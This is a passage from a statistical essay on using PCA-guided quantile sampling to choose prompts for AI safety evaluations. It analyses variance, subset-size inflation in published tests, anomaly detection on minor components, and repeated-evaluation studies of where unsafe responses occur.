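The gain can be large when failures are common and concentrated. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts fail, all of them in the top two bins, where half the prompts fail. Proportional allocation then cuts the variance by 44 percent and the standard error from 1.31 to 0.97 percentage points. Cochran reports a larger gain in estimating the total 1930 population of 64 large American cities from a sample of 24. Putting the 16 largest cities in one stratum and the other 48 in another reduced the variance by about two thirds under proportional allocation.

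Stratifying reduces variance much less when the strata have similar rates. DaCoTA gives examples with three equal-sized strata and an overall rate of 50 percent. Simple random sampling has 1.74 times the variance of the stratified design when the strata have rates of 10, 50 and 90 percent, but only 1.03 times when the rates are 40, 50 and 60 percent.

For rare failures the gain nearly disappears, even if they are as concentrated as they can be. If all failures lie in one of L equally filled bins, the variance falls by the fraction

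P(L − 1)/(1 − P).

In the running example, the failure rate P is 0.0004. If all four failing prompts fall in one of ten bins, stratifying reduces the variance by 0.36 percent, and the standard error drops from 0.0872 to 0.0870 percentage points. Simple random sampling would match that with about two more runs. If the four prompts fall in four different bins out of ten, the variance drops by only 0.06 percent. With 25 equally filled cells and all four prompts in one cell, it drops by 0.96 percent, equivalent to about five more runs.

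Even the worst bin is almost the same as the others. Only four of its 1,000 prompts fail, a rate of 0.4 percent, and none fail in the other bins. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from whether the draw within the worst bin includes any of those four, and fixing the size of the draw does not affect this.

With two components, PCA-QS also has a modest effect on how closely a subset resembles the full data. *PCA-Guided Quantile Sampling* reports energy distances for seven real datasets at δ = 0.05. PCA-QS was clearly closer to the full data than simple random sampling on credit-card records (0.0039 against 0.0050) and gamma-ray telescope measurements (0.0031 against 0.0045), and slightly closer on news articles. The two methods tied on particle collisions and songs. Simple random sampling did better on both sets of brain recordings, with 0.0026 against 0.0035 on one and a very small difference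 on the other.

One of the paper's simulated tests shows much larger advantages, but its figures suggest that the comparison was unfair. The scores for simple random sampling change with the number of components, even though the method does not use components. Its maximum mean discrepancy scores are 0.6667, 0.4000, 0.2000 and 0.0952 for 3, 5, 10 and 21 components, and each score equals two divided by the number of components. With the paper's settings, pairs of different items contribute almost nothing to this measure, so its value depends mainly on how many items the sample contains. We would expect these scores if the random samples had held only 3, 5, 10 and 21 items. The PCA-QS score, 0.0067, would fit a sample of about 300.

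Stratification can achieve more when the evaluator forms the strata from predictions of the outcome. Fogliato and colleagues estimated the accuracy of CLIP, a model that can classify images, on a range of tasks. They grouped the images into ten strata by the predicted chance that CLIP would classify them correctly, based on its own confidence or a stronger model's. Compared with simple random sampling, their best designs needed about a tenth as many labelled images on one task, about a fifth as many on another, and just as many on a third. Strata based on predicted correctness generally gave more precise estimates than strata based on image embeddings, which are closer to the features that PCA-QS would use for prompts.

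Those tasks measured overall accuracy, but rare failures require much more precise predictions. To halve the variance in the running example, an evaluator would need to put the four failing prompts in a stratum of about eight. A 5 percent draw from that stratum would be about 0.4 prompts, which the evaluator would have to round to zero or one.

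## What happens when there are more cells than items

With one or two components, the cells are large and rounding up hardly matters. Each added component multiplies the number of cells by the number of bins, so the same items are spread over more cells. Soon a typical cell holds three items. Five percent of three is 0.15, which PCA-QS rounds up to one item, so each of the three has a 33 percent chance of entering the subset, and an item alone in its cell always enters.

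An item's inclusion probability is ⌈δN_g⌉/N_g, where N_g is the number of items in its cell. At δ = 0.05, it falls from 100 percent for an item alone in its cell to 50 percent in a cell of two, 10 percent in a cell of ten and 5 percent in a cell of 20. It rises to 9.5 percent in a cell of 21, where the evaluator draws a second item, but is only 5.2 percent in a cell of 401. The finding that PCA-QS detects rare failures about as often as simple random sampling therefore holds only when the cells contain many items.

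### How fast the subset grows

Suppose that the components are independent, so that each of the C cells is equally likely to receive any given item. With N items, a cell holds λ = N/C of them on average, and the number in a particular cell approximately follows a Poisson distribution. The expected size of the subset is then

C × Σ_j e^(−λ) (λ^j / j!) ⌈δj⌉,

where the sum runs over every possible number of items j in a cell. At δ = 0.05, the rounded share is 1 for any cell with 1 to 20 items. Once almost no cell holds more than 20, the expected size is simply the expected number of occupied cells, C(1 − e^(−λ)).

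With five components and five bins per component, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 cells, so 10,000 prompts average 3.2 per cell. About 4 percent of the cells are empty (e^(−3.2) = 0.041), and the evaluator draws one prompt from each of the other 2,998. The table repeats the calculation for one to seven components. Its last column assumes that four failing prompts are scattered at random among the cells.

| Components | Cells | Average prompts per cell | Expected subset | Chance of including a failing prompt |
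|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2,000 | 500 | 19% |
| 2 | 25 | 400 | 510 | 19% |
| 3 | 125 | 80 | 560 | 21% |
| 4 | 625 | 16 | 710 | 25% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3.2 | 3,000 | 76% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.64 | 7,400 | over 99% |
| 7 | 78,125 | 0.13 | 9,400 | over 99% |

The jump comes between four and five components. With four, a cell holds 16 prompts and its 5 percent share is 0.8, so rounding up to 1 adds little. With five, a cell holds 3.2 prompts on average and its share is 0.16, so rounding up to 1 multiplies the share by about six.

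The detection probability also rises, but only because the evaluator runs more prompts. A simple random sample of 3,000 prompts would have the same 76 percent chance of including at least one of the four.

Real components are rarely independent, and dependence usually puts the items in fewer cells. The evaluator can still bound the subset's size without running the model by counting the occupied cells. The subset contains at least one item per occupied cell and at least δN items in total. Rounding adds less than one item per occupied cell to δN. An evaluator who wants 500 prompts and finds 2,000 occupied cells will get between 2,000 and 2,500.

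### The recommended settings

*PCA-Guided Quantile Sampling* recommends 12 to 15 components, 15 to 20 bins per component, a retention rate of 5 to 10 percent and at least 1,000 items. Twelve components with 15 bins each make 15¹², or about 130 trillion, cells. The paper's worked example has 100,000 items with 50 features, so a retention rate of 5 percent should leave 5,000 items. If the components were independent, the chance that even one pair of items shared a cell would be about 1 in 26,000. Because each occupied cell keeps at least one item, the subset would then almost certainly be the whole dataset. The subset could have 5,000 items only if the data occupied at most 5,000 cells.

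The lighter settings do not avoid this. For fast processing, the paper suggests 6 to 10 components and 10 to 15 bins, which makes at least a million cells. If the components are independent, an evaluation set of 10,000 prompts would shrink only to about 9,950. For data with five or fewer features, the paper advises using every component, as many bins as features, and at least 500 items. Five features give 3,125 cells, so about 460 of 500 items would remain. For finding outliers, the paper recommends 20 to 30 bins with 12 to 20 components, which makes even more cells.

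The authors reach these settings by balancing the terms for components and bins in their error formula, and so raise both together. The formula has no term for rounding. They do warn that too many bins make the cut points unstable when data are scarce, but that warning is about the bins on a single component, which can all be well filled even when nearly all the cells are empty.

Foo and Chang (2026) address the problem more directly, suggesting merging adjacent groups or oversampling where groups are sparse. In one of their simulations, two to five components gave the best balance. On a set of 10,000 prompts with five bins, up to four components would keep the subset near its intended size.

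### Subset size in the published tests

The published comparisons with random sampling are fair only if both methods select about the same number of items. The Python script printed in *PCA-Guided Quantile Sampling* does not ensure this. It is set to select 1,000 training rows out of 99,000, cuts each component into ten bins and uses enough components to account for 70 percent of the variation. For the script's nearly unstructured simulated data, that takes about 35 components, or 10³⁵ cells. The script takes at least one row from every occupied cell and never trims the result to 1,000. As printed, it would train one classifier on essentially all 99,000 rows and the other on 1,000 random ones. The paper reports that PCA-QS gave better results with most of the five kinds of classifier tested. If those results came from this script, they mostly show the benefit of more data.

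The tests on real data show a similar sign. The table gives the paper's energy distances (lower is closer) for records of 30,000 credit-card clients.

| Method | 1% retention | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-QS, 2 components | 0.0205 | 0.0039 | 0.0024 |
| PCA-QS, 10 components | 0.0031 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
| Simple random sampling | 0.0213 | 0.0050 | 0.0028 |

A sample that grows tenfold should resemble the full data much more closely, and both the random samples and the two-component samples do. With ten components the score stays the same, as it would if the number of occupied cells, rather than the retention rate, determined the size of the subset. The apparent sevenfold advantage at 1 percent would then come from comparing a large subset with a random sample of 300 clients. With two components, where rounding matters less, that advantage nearly disappears.

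The authors may have computed the distances on a limited number of rows, which would keep the scores from falling below a certain level. That could explain why a subset containing almost all the clients scores 0.0031 rather than closer to zero. On the particle-collision data, every method scores 0.0028 at both 5 and 10 percent. The ten-component scores are similarly flat for the telescope measurements and both sets of brain recordings.

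The strongest result for rare events concerns air pressure system failures in heavy Scania trucks. Classifiers trained on PCA-QS subsets with 21 components flagged 92.6% of real failures (their *recall*), compared with 81.1% for classifiers trained on random samples. On the 375 failing trucks in the test data, that is about 347 detections against 304. The PCA-QS classifiers also raised about 107 more false alarms, and their F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was slightly lower (0.605 against 0.611).

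The paper does not give the sizes of the training samples, but they can be estimated from the column of classifier thresholds, because the printed script sets the threshold to the share of failures in the training sample. For the random samples, the average threshold is 0.0167, which matches the 1,000 failures among 60,000 training records that *A Cost-Sensitive Transformer Model for Prognostics Under Highly Imbalanced Industrial Data* (2024) gives for this dataset. The threshold's standard deviation across runs is 0.0016, about what random samples of 6,000 records would produce. With PCA-QS, the standard deviation is 0.0008 for 5 components, 0.0005 for 10 and 0.0002 for 21. If those subsets varied like random samples, they would hold roughly 17,000, 31,000 and 50,000 records. Stratification can also reduce the variation, so these estimates are rough and may be too high. But they increase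 with the number of components, which is the effect rounding up would have.

A classifier trained on 6,000 random records has about 100 failures to learn from. One trained on 50,000 records could have nearly all 1,000, and that difference alone may explain the higher recall. A fair test would use a random sample with as many records as PCA-QS kept.

The same paper also reports results for predicting credit-card default, but the F1, recall and precision for that task are identical to those for the trucks, including the standard deviations. The figures appear to belong to the trucks, because the detected and missed failures add up to 375. The paper therefore seems to contain no separate classification results for credit default.

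### The 2026 experiments

The later paper by Foo and Chang only partly avoids the problem. In one simulation, with 10,000 rows and 500 features, they fitted a linear regression to each subset and measured its error on the full data. The error was 0.238 for PCA-QS with the number of components chosen automatically, and 0.464 for leverage score sampling. Foo and Chang present the PCA-QS result as nearly matching the full model's accuracy with a subset of the data.

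But the method chose about 266 components. Even with two bins on each, that makes some 10⁸⁰ cells, so every row would be alone in its cell. The noise in this simulation has a variance of 0.25, and a regression fitted to all 10,000 rows has an expected error of

0.25 × (1 − 500/10,000) = 0.2375,

which matches the reported 0.238. The scores for leverage sampling, and for PCA-QS with two or five components, are what about 1,000 rows would give. With ten components the error was 0.403, equivalent to roughly 1,170 rows, so that version cannot have combined five bins per component with untrimmed rounding.

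When Foo and Chang repeated the simulation with 100,000 rows, PCA-QS had an energy distance of 0.00005, compared with 0.0018 for random sampling, and its results hardly varied over 1,000 runs, as would happen if the subset contained nearly all the rows. In their comparison on four real datasets, PCA-QS also selected its own components, so sample sizes may again differ. Even so, random sampling had the lower energy distance on two of the datasets, bike rentals (0.020 against 0.023) and news articles (0.016 against 1.428).

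Other experiments in the paper show no sign of inflated subsets. In the simulation used for the previous section's comparison with leverage sampling, regression errors were almost the same for PCA-QS (1.0749) and simple random sampling (1.0745). Foo and Chang also combined PCA-QS with rules from experimental design that pick the most informative rows within each group. Under one such rule, the error was 0.3125 or 0.3126 for every number of components from one to five, which suggests that the sample size was fixed at around 2,500 rows and that the extra cells contributed nothing.

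The clustering test of PCA-QS used 20 percent of a forest cover dataset. In 889 of 1,000 runs, a standard measure of cluster separation differed from its value on the full data by less than 0.05. Neither this test nor the ones with experimental design compared PCA-QS with a random subset of the same size, so we can't tell from them whether PCA-QS helped.

### A larger subset, fewer cells or a trimmed one

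An evaluator who has prompts in thousands of sparse cells can accept the larger subset. In the example with five components, this means doing 3,000 runs instead of 500. The extra runs find more failures, but the evaluator should compare the result with a random sample of 3,000.

Using fewer cells limits the number of extra runs. Rounding adds about half an item per cell on average when the cells are well filled, so 49 cells (two components with seven bins each) would turn a planned 500 runs into about 525. Merging sparse cells with their neighbours has a similar effect. Both methods return every item's inclusion probability to about 0.05, so isolated items are no longer more likely to be sampled.

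The evaluator can also draw the large subset and then delete items at random until 500 remain. In the five-component example, each of the 3,000 selected prompts has a one in six chance of being kept. About 400 of the 10,000 prompts are alone in their cells, and the deletion lowers each one's chance of inclusion from 100 percent to 17 percent. The chance is 5.6 percent for a prompt in a cell of three and 1.7 percent for one in a cell of ten. If all four failing prompts are alone in their cells, the trimmed subset includes at least one of them 52 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for simple random sampling. If each shares its cell with nine harmless prompts, the trimmed subset includes at least one failing prompt only 6.5 percent of the time.

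Evaluators who want many cells but equal inclusion probabilities can use the *cube method*, which avoids rounding up. Each item starts with its intended probability, such as 0.05. An algorithm then repeatedly raises some probabilities and lowers others at random, keeping each stratum's total constant, until nearly all of them are 0 or 1. A final step settles the rest. At a probability of 0.05, a cell of three prompts would normally supply one prompt 15 percent of the time and none otherwise, while the whole subset stays at 500.

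*Enhanced Cube Implementation For Highly Stratified Population* (Jauslin, Eustache and Tillé, 2021) made this practical for large numbers of small strata. The paper tested a new algorithm on 2,025 hectares of Swiss land, three in each of 675 municipalities. An earlier algorithm worked well when the target was two hectares per municipality but slowed sharply when it was 1.4, and the new one was considerably faster. The method solves the size problem for a safety evaluator, but the chance of catching one of four failing prompts returns to at most 20 percent.

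### One item from every occupied cell

Evaluators can also use the effect of rounding up deliberately. Instead of setting a retention rate, they draw exactly one item from every occupied cell and choose the number of cells to fit the budget. The subset then covers every combination of bins that occurs in the evaluation set. If four failing prompts have a cell to themselves, the subset will include one of them, whereas proportional allocation without rounding would usually miss all four.

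Biologists use a related design to shrink datasets that record gene activity in individual biological cells. *Geometric sketching* covers the data with boxes of equal size and gives every occupied box the same weight, however many biological cells it contains. MIT News reports that one such sketch captured a rare group of inflammatory macrophages, a type of immune cell, that other methods missed.

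Boxes of equal size suit this purpose better than quantile cells. An extreme prompt would probably have a box to itself, instead of sharing an outer quantile bin with many ordinary prompts. An item is alone in a quantile cell because its combination of ranks is unusual, but it may still lie close to other items.

However, covering sparse regions distorts proportions. Gingerich, Goods and Frost (2025), in *Benchmarking sketching methods on spatial transcriptomics data*, compared such designs on tissue samples where each biological cell's position is known. They note that uniform random sampling often misses rare cell types. But the designs based on gene activity took too many cells from highly variable regions and too few from homogeneous ones. In a breast cancer sample, for instance, they took a larger share of cells from the ducts and early tumours. An evaluator would likewise get a distorted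 failure rate from the raw results and have to weight each prompt by the number of items in its quantile cell.

Even a weighted estimate's uncertainty is hard to measure, because a single prompt gives no information about how much results vary within its cell. *Bayesian Estimation of Variance under Fine Stratification via Mean-Variance Smoothing* (2026) notes that drawing one unit per stratum gives more control over a sample's composition than drawing two or more, but makes variance difficult to estimate. The usual workaround is to pair neighbouring strata that should be similar and use the squared difference between their results, as *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (2026) does for computer simulations. When failures are rare, nearly every pair consists of two passes. If no prompt in the subset fails, the estimated variance is zero, even though the evaluator has not run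 most of the evaluation set.

Coverage also works badly when failures occur among near-identical items. If each scenario in Anthropic's computer-use tests filled one cell, the evaluator would keep one of that scenario's 200 attack attempts, so each of the two successful attempts would have a 0.5 percent chance of being kept.

The items' inclusion probabilities add up to the size of the subset under any design. Drawing one item per cell therefore raises the chance of including isolated items and lowers it for items in crowded cells. On average, this includes more failures than a random sample of the same size if failing items are more isolated than the average item. The truck data in *PCA-Guided Quantile Sampling* suggest that this is uncertain. Failures made up 1.67 percent of the training records. If the thresholds record the share of failures in each subset, that share was only 1.48 percent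 with 5 components, so PCA-QS included failures less often than other records. The share was 1.67 percent with 10 components and 1.91 percent with 21, when the subset probably contained most of the data.

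## Whether failures lie at the ends of the leading components

Sampling more prompts from the ends of a component would catch more failures only if the failures lie there. An evaluator who expects to find them there assumes that failing prompts are unusual and that unusual prompts have extreme scores on the leading components. Simple arithmetic gives reason to doubt the second assumption.

### How little a rare group adds to the variance

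A rare group can create a leading component only if it adds a lot of variance. Suppose that a share ε of the items forms a group whose average lies a distance Δ from the average of the other items. The overall average then lies εΔ from the average of the other items and (1 − ε)Δ from that of the group. Along the line that joins them, the gap adds

(1 − ε)(εΔ)² + ε((1 − ε)Δ)² = ε(1 − ε)Δ²

to the variance.

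In the running example, ε is 0.0004. If the four failing prompts lie together, ten standard deviations from the other 9,996, they add 0.0004 × 0.9996 × 100, or about 0.04, to the variance in that direction, raising it from 1 to 1.04. In a table of 10,000 items with 1,000 unrelated features, the first component has a variance of about 1.7 by chance alone, so the extra 0.04 would go unnoticed.

A group of 100 items at the same distance adds about 1, and a group of 1,000, such as the coding tasks in the earlier example, adds 9. The leading components therefore mostly reflect differences between large groups, or gradual differences across the whole set. Four items, such as corrupted records, can dominate a component only if they are much further away; at 100 standard deviations, they would add 4.

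With many embeddings even this is impossible. Software often scales every embedding to a length of 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. Four prompts in 10,000 can then add at most 0.0016 to the variance in any direction, unless the evaluator rescales the coordinates. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, embedded 915,225 Reddit comments with several models. For mpnet, a model trained to place similar sentences close together, their figures imply that the first component has a variance of roughly 0.03, nearly twenty times what the four prompts could add.

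A rare group can still appear at the end of a leading component, but only if ordinary items also vary in the group's direction. Suppose the first component has a standard deviation of 5, most other directions have a standard deviation of 1, and the group lies 10 units from the centre. If the group lies exactly along the first component, its average is 2 standard deviations out, and about 76 percent of its members fall in the top tenth. If it lies at 45 degrees to the component, about 55 percent do. If it lies at a right angle, 10 percent do, the same as for any other items. With a thousand features, a direction unrelated to the first component is almost always nearly at a right angle to it.

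### Anomalies on the minor components

Researchers who look for anomalies have long used *minor components*, the directions along which items vary least. For example, the length and difficulty ratings of the eight prompts never differ by more than 1. A ninth prompt with a length of 3 and a difficulty of 7 would have a sum of 10, which puts it near the middle of the first component. Neither rating is unusual by itself, but the combination is. The prompt would stand out only on the second component, which measures the difference between the ratings.

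Shyu, Chen and colleagues (2003), in *A Novel Anomaly Detection Scheme Based on Principal Component Classifier*, built a detector of network attacks on this idea. They computed components from 34 features of 5,000 normal connections, after removing the most extreme 0.5 percent. For each new connection, they calculated one score from the five leading components, which accounted for about half the variation, and another from the six or seven components with the least variance. Each score was a sum of squares,

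Σ yᵢ²/λᵢ,

where yᵢ is the connection's position on component i and λᵢ is that component's variance. Dividing by the variance means that a small deviation counts for a lot in a direction where normal connections hardly differ. The detector raised an alarm if either score was too high.

At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the leading components alone caught about 97 percent of all attacks, and adding the minor components raised this to about 99 percent. But attacks that probe a network for weaknesses, which made up 414 of the 39,674 attacks in the test, were harder to catch. At a false alarm rate of 10 percent, the leading components caught 64 percent of them, the minor components 67 percent and the two together 83 percent. Each set of components therefore caught many probes that the other missed. Some attacks escaped both because they looked like normal traffic.

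The separation was clearer in a study of images, where the components that best described how ordinary pictures differ were less useful than the rest for spotting strange pictures. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, studied the internal features of a network that sorts pictures into ten classes. The first nine of 512 components classified the pictures with 94.1 percent accuracy, the same as all 512, while the other 503 gave only 20.5 percent. Kamoi and Kobayashi then tried to tell these familiar pictures from photographs of house numbers, which the network had never seen. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar picture gets a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one. AUROC was 88 percent with the first nine components and 94 percent with the rest, both far above the 50 percent expected from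 guessing.

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, found a similar pattern in medical images. When they compressed and reconstructed each image's features, the errors on unfamiliar images, relative to familiar ones, were 1.64 times larger in low-variance directions than in high-variance ones. *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?* (2019) derives that, for data with two variables, the minor component is usually more sensitive to a change in the data, especially when the change affects few variables. Simulations with more variables agreed on average, but the results depended heavily on how the variables were correlated and on what changed.

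But minor components are not always better. *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection* (2023) reports a search in which the most useful components came from both ends of the ranking. An evaluator who replaced the leading components with minor ones would therefore still be guessing which components are useful. A typical embedding also has hundreds of minor components, many of which may be noise.

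All of these studies concern unusual inputs, but a prompt can be unusual without causing a failure. The network attacks were dangerous because someone designed them to be, whereas a strange prompt in a safety evaluation may get a good answer. Ordinary prompts can also cause failures, as with the language model that miscalculated two sevenths of 84 in a school problem.

### What the leading components of a text embedding measure

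*PCA-Guided Quantile Sampling* suggests keeping enough components to explain 90 or 95 percent of the variance. For embeddings, this would usually mean hundreds of components, but an evaluator with 10,000 prompts and five bins per component can use only about four. In the two sentence-embedding models that Liu and Shu tested, the first component carried 3 to 4 percent of the variance, so four components would carry at most about 16 percent, and the bins would ignore the rest.

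The leading components often capture variation that has little to do with what a prompt asks for. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) embedded summaries of Swiss court cases in German and French, and the first component separated the two languages almost perfectly. If half the prompts in an evaluation set were German and half French, ten quantile bins along such a component would be five German bins and five French ones. These bins would help if the model failed mainly in one language, but they would do little to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

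The source of a text can have a similar effect. When Fan and colleagues grouped senators' tweets and summaries of congressional bills by their embeddings, many groups contained texts mostly from one source, even though the subjects overlapped. If a safety evaluation pools several benchmarks, the leading components could likewise separate the benchmarks by writing style.

Text length is another common influence. Liu and Shu examined DeBERTa, a general language model not trained to compare sentences. They subtracted the average embedding, as principal component analysis does, and measured how similar the Reddit comments were in each month. The contributions from the first direction and from directions 2 to 5 both correlated strongly with the comments' average length, at 0.84 and 0.83. In the unadjusted mpnet embeddings, length had a weaker influence, mainly in components 6 to 20. *An Automated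 Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) reports no strong correlation between length and any component in another embedding model, across 4,410 texts. An evaluator cannot assume that the first component measures length, but can easily check by comparing its scores with word counts.

Some leading components depend more on the embedding model than on the texts. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) compares word embeddings from *War and Peace*, *Great Expectations*, *On the Origin of Species* and *Ulysses*. The first component was essentially the same for all four books. The second was partly specific to each book. One end of it had military words for *War and Peace* and words about rivers for *Great Expectations*.

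*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related effect inside a language model. In a case study, removing the top component at one layer mainly changed the format of the response, so that the model answered directly. This evidence concerns the model's internal state, which an evaluator would not have before running the prompt.

Developers of embeddings sometimes discard the leading components for these reasons. In *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025) dropped the first 1 percent of components (seven of 768). Their embeddings then did better at comparing meanings, especially across languages. PCA-QS would build its cells from those same leading components.

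Small differences can also be lost, as with the two agent tasks that differed only in the user's approval. *SIM* (2026), a method for finding anomalies within a text, is based on the observation that a local anomaly usually affects only a few dimensions of the embedding and barely moves it overall. Conversely, Ling and colleagues warn that prompts which look diverse in embedding space may still test similar abilities.

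### Hidden failures among 5,694 prompts

A more direct test is to run a model many times on every prompt and see where the failures lie. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) did this in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, using 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark whose risk categories come from regulations and company policies. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, each responded to every prompt 5 times and then, in a separate run, 150 more times. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was safe.

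| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 5 responses | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 150 responses | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts that failed only in the longer run | 790 | 214 |

The share of unsafe responses hardly changed, but the number of failing prompts doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Both results would be expected if many prompts have a low probability of failing on any one response. A prompt that fails 2 percent of the time has about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in 5 responses and a 95 percent chance in 150. Five responses per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the overall rate of unsafe responses but missed about half of Qwen's failing prompts.

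Broadwater and Broadwater then tried to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail in the longer run. They represented each prompt by its 1,024-dimensional embedding and 35 simple text features, such as word count and readability, and trained a classifier on the results of the first five responses. Each time, they excluded from training any prompts that shared an intent with those to be ranked, so that the classifier could not simply recognise reworded versions of the same request.

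For Qwen, 201 of the 493 prompts in the top tenth of the ranking failed, or 40.8 percent, compared with 16.0 percent of all the apparently safe prompts. That is 2.54 times as many as a random tenth would contain (95 percent confidence interval 2.30 to 2.81). For Gemma, 40 of 561 failed, which is 1.87 times as many (1.34 to 2.36). But about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four fifths of Gemma's lay outside the top tenth.

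The table compares this ranking with others. Each figure is the number of hidden failures in the top tenth of a ranking, divided by the number expected by chance.

| Ranking | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, embedding and text features | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Classifier, text features only | 2.48 | 1.12 |
| Average similarity to the five nearest known failures | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Logistic regression, embedding and text features | 1.63 | 1.54 |
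| Classifier, distances to neighbouring prompts and similar features | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |

A prompt's position in embedding space clearly carries some information about failure, since ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures worked almost as well as the best classifier. This means that failing prompts tend to lie near one another, not that they lie far from other prompts. The features that measure how isolated a prompt is were much less useful. For Gemma, a classifier using them found 26 hidden failures where chance would give about 21, and that difference could easily be luck. Even Qwen's figure of 1.62 does not show that isolated prompts fail more often, because the classifier could have learned that prompts in crowded regions do.

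The experiment did not test the leading components. Broadwater and Broadwater computed two of them for a plot but gave the classifier all 1,024 embedding coordinates. A cluster of failing prompts could lie in the middle of every leading component and still be easy to find by similarity. The logistic regression is the closest comparison because it also ranks prompts along a single direction, although that direction, unlike a component, was chosen to separate failures from other prompts. It did worse than similarity to known failures, which suggests that the failures form several clusters instead of gathering at one end of a single direction. It may also have done worse because it had to fit more than 1,000 weights.

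The failures in this experiment were also not rare. More than a quarter of the prompts made Qwen fail at least once in 150 responses, and about 5 percent made Gemma fail. The classifier had hundreds of failing prompts to learn from for Qwen and 84 for Gemma. If only 4 prompts in 10,000 caused failures, an evaluator might have no examples. A smaller test on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, shows how little evidence remains when there are fewer failures. Without a safety instruction, Qwen had 21 hidden failures, and the top tenth of the ranking contained 3 of them, compared with about 2 expected by chance.

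Errors by the judge make the counts less certain. A person who graded 200 responses agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 80 percent of them. With 150 responses to each prompt, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000 would mark 14 percent of harmless prompts as failing. Gemma's low count suggests that the judge wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of its safe responses, but some apparent failures may be prompts whose answers the judge tends to misgrade.

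### Checking a component against known failures

An evaluator can use prompts that made earlier models fail to test whether failures lie at the ends of the leading components. The evaluator first computes the components from the full evaluation set, using the same embedding that will define the bins, and cuts each component into ten quantile bins. For each component, the evaluator then counts how many of the known failures fall in the two outermost bins.

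If failures are unrelated to a component, each has a 20 percent chance of landing in one of the two outer bins, which each hold a tenth of the prompts. Of 40 known failures, 8 would land there on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. If 20 land there, the component is informative, since chance would produce 20 or more only about once in 46,000 times. Prompts in the outer bins would then be failing at four times the rate of the others.

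An evaluator who tries many components will eventually find one that looks informative by luck. A single component has about a 4 percent chance of reaching a count of 13 or more by luck, so many researchers would accept such a count as evidence. But among 20 unrelated components, the chance that at least one reaches 13 is about 59 percent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error probability, here 5 percent, by the number of components tried.

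| Components tried | Failures needed in the two outer tenths, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 10 | 16 |
| 20 | 17 |

A count of 20 passes in every row. The correction must also cover other choices the evaluator made after looking at the data, such as trying several embeddings or switching from the outer tenths to a middle bin that happened to contain many failures.

Known failures are often near-copies of one another, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the 40 prompts are 5 versions each of 8 requests, they may provide little more evidence than 8 independent observations, so the evaluator should count each request once. For a single component, 5 of the 8 requests would then have to lie in the top or bottom tenth to suggest that failures concentrate there.

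The number of failures expected at the ends by chance also depends on how people found the failures. Suppose an earlier team mainly tested long, elaborate prompts, and 40 percent of the prompts they tried lie in the outer tenths of a component that measures length. On average, 16 of the 40 failures would then lie there by chance, and a count of 20 or more would occur about 13 percent of the time. The right comparison is with all the prompts the team tested, including those that produced no failure.

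When very few failures are known, only an extreme result is informative. With four known failures, at least three would have to lie in the outer tenths of a single component, and a lower count would not show that the component is useless. A component may also pass for a trivial reason, such as separating two languages when the model fails mainly in one of them. Dividing the prompts by language would then be simpler and more precise.

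A component that passes the check improves the search only if the evaluator then samples its informative bins more heavily than PCA-QS does.

### Why a new model may fail elsewhere

Failures from earlier models help predict the next model's failures only if the models tend to fail on similar prompts, and the comparison of Qwen and Gemma gives reason to doubt that they do. Text features alone accounted for nearly all the success of Qwen's ranking but barely helped with Gemma. Among the longest tenth of prompts, Gemma had 1.64 times as many hidden failures as expected by chance, while Qwen had fewer than expected. A component that measured length could therefore pass the check on one model's failures and mislead an evaluator about the other, even with the same prompts and judge.

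Successive models from one developer may have more in common, but the developer also works to remove the failures it knows about. If training fixes most of the failures at one end of a component, the remaining ones may lie mainly elsewhere. New abilities also create new ways to fail. A model that can work for hours with software tools may get into trouble on tasks that its predecessor abandoned after a few steps and that never appeared among the known failures. When a failure depends on a single value in a prompt, such as one fraction in a word problem, changing that value may barely change the embedding.

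Ling and colleagues describe the same difficulty with ordinary benchmarks. Methods that choose test items by how earlier models answered them can lose much of their advantage when a new model is substantially better than those models, and random sampling may then do about as well.

The evaluator can at least measure how well a component has carried over from older models to the most recent one, by choosing the component using only the older models' failures and then counting where the recent model's failures lie. This count needs no correction for the number of components tried, because the choice did not use the recent failures. If 20 of 40 older failures lay in the outer tenths but only 9 of 40 recent ones do, the component has probably stopped being useful, and the evaluator has little reason to favour its ends when testing the next model.

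## Choosing how many items to take from each bin

If an evaluator has evidence that failures lie at the ends of a component, they can take more items from the ends than PCA-QS does, and fewer from the middle. The examples below use the same 10,000 prompts, four failures and 500 runs as the running example, but split the prompts into two groups. The *outer group* is the 200 prompts with the most extreme scores on one component, 100 at each end. The *inner group* is the other 9,800 prompts.

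### Equal numbers and narrower outer bins

Let N be the size of the evaluation set, n the size of the subset and N_h the number of items in bin h. Proportional allocation takes

n_h = n × N_h/N

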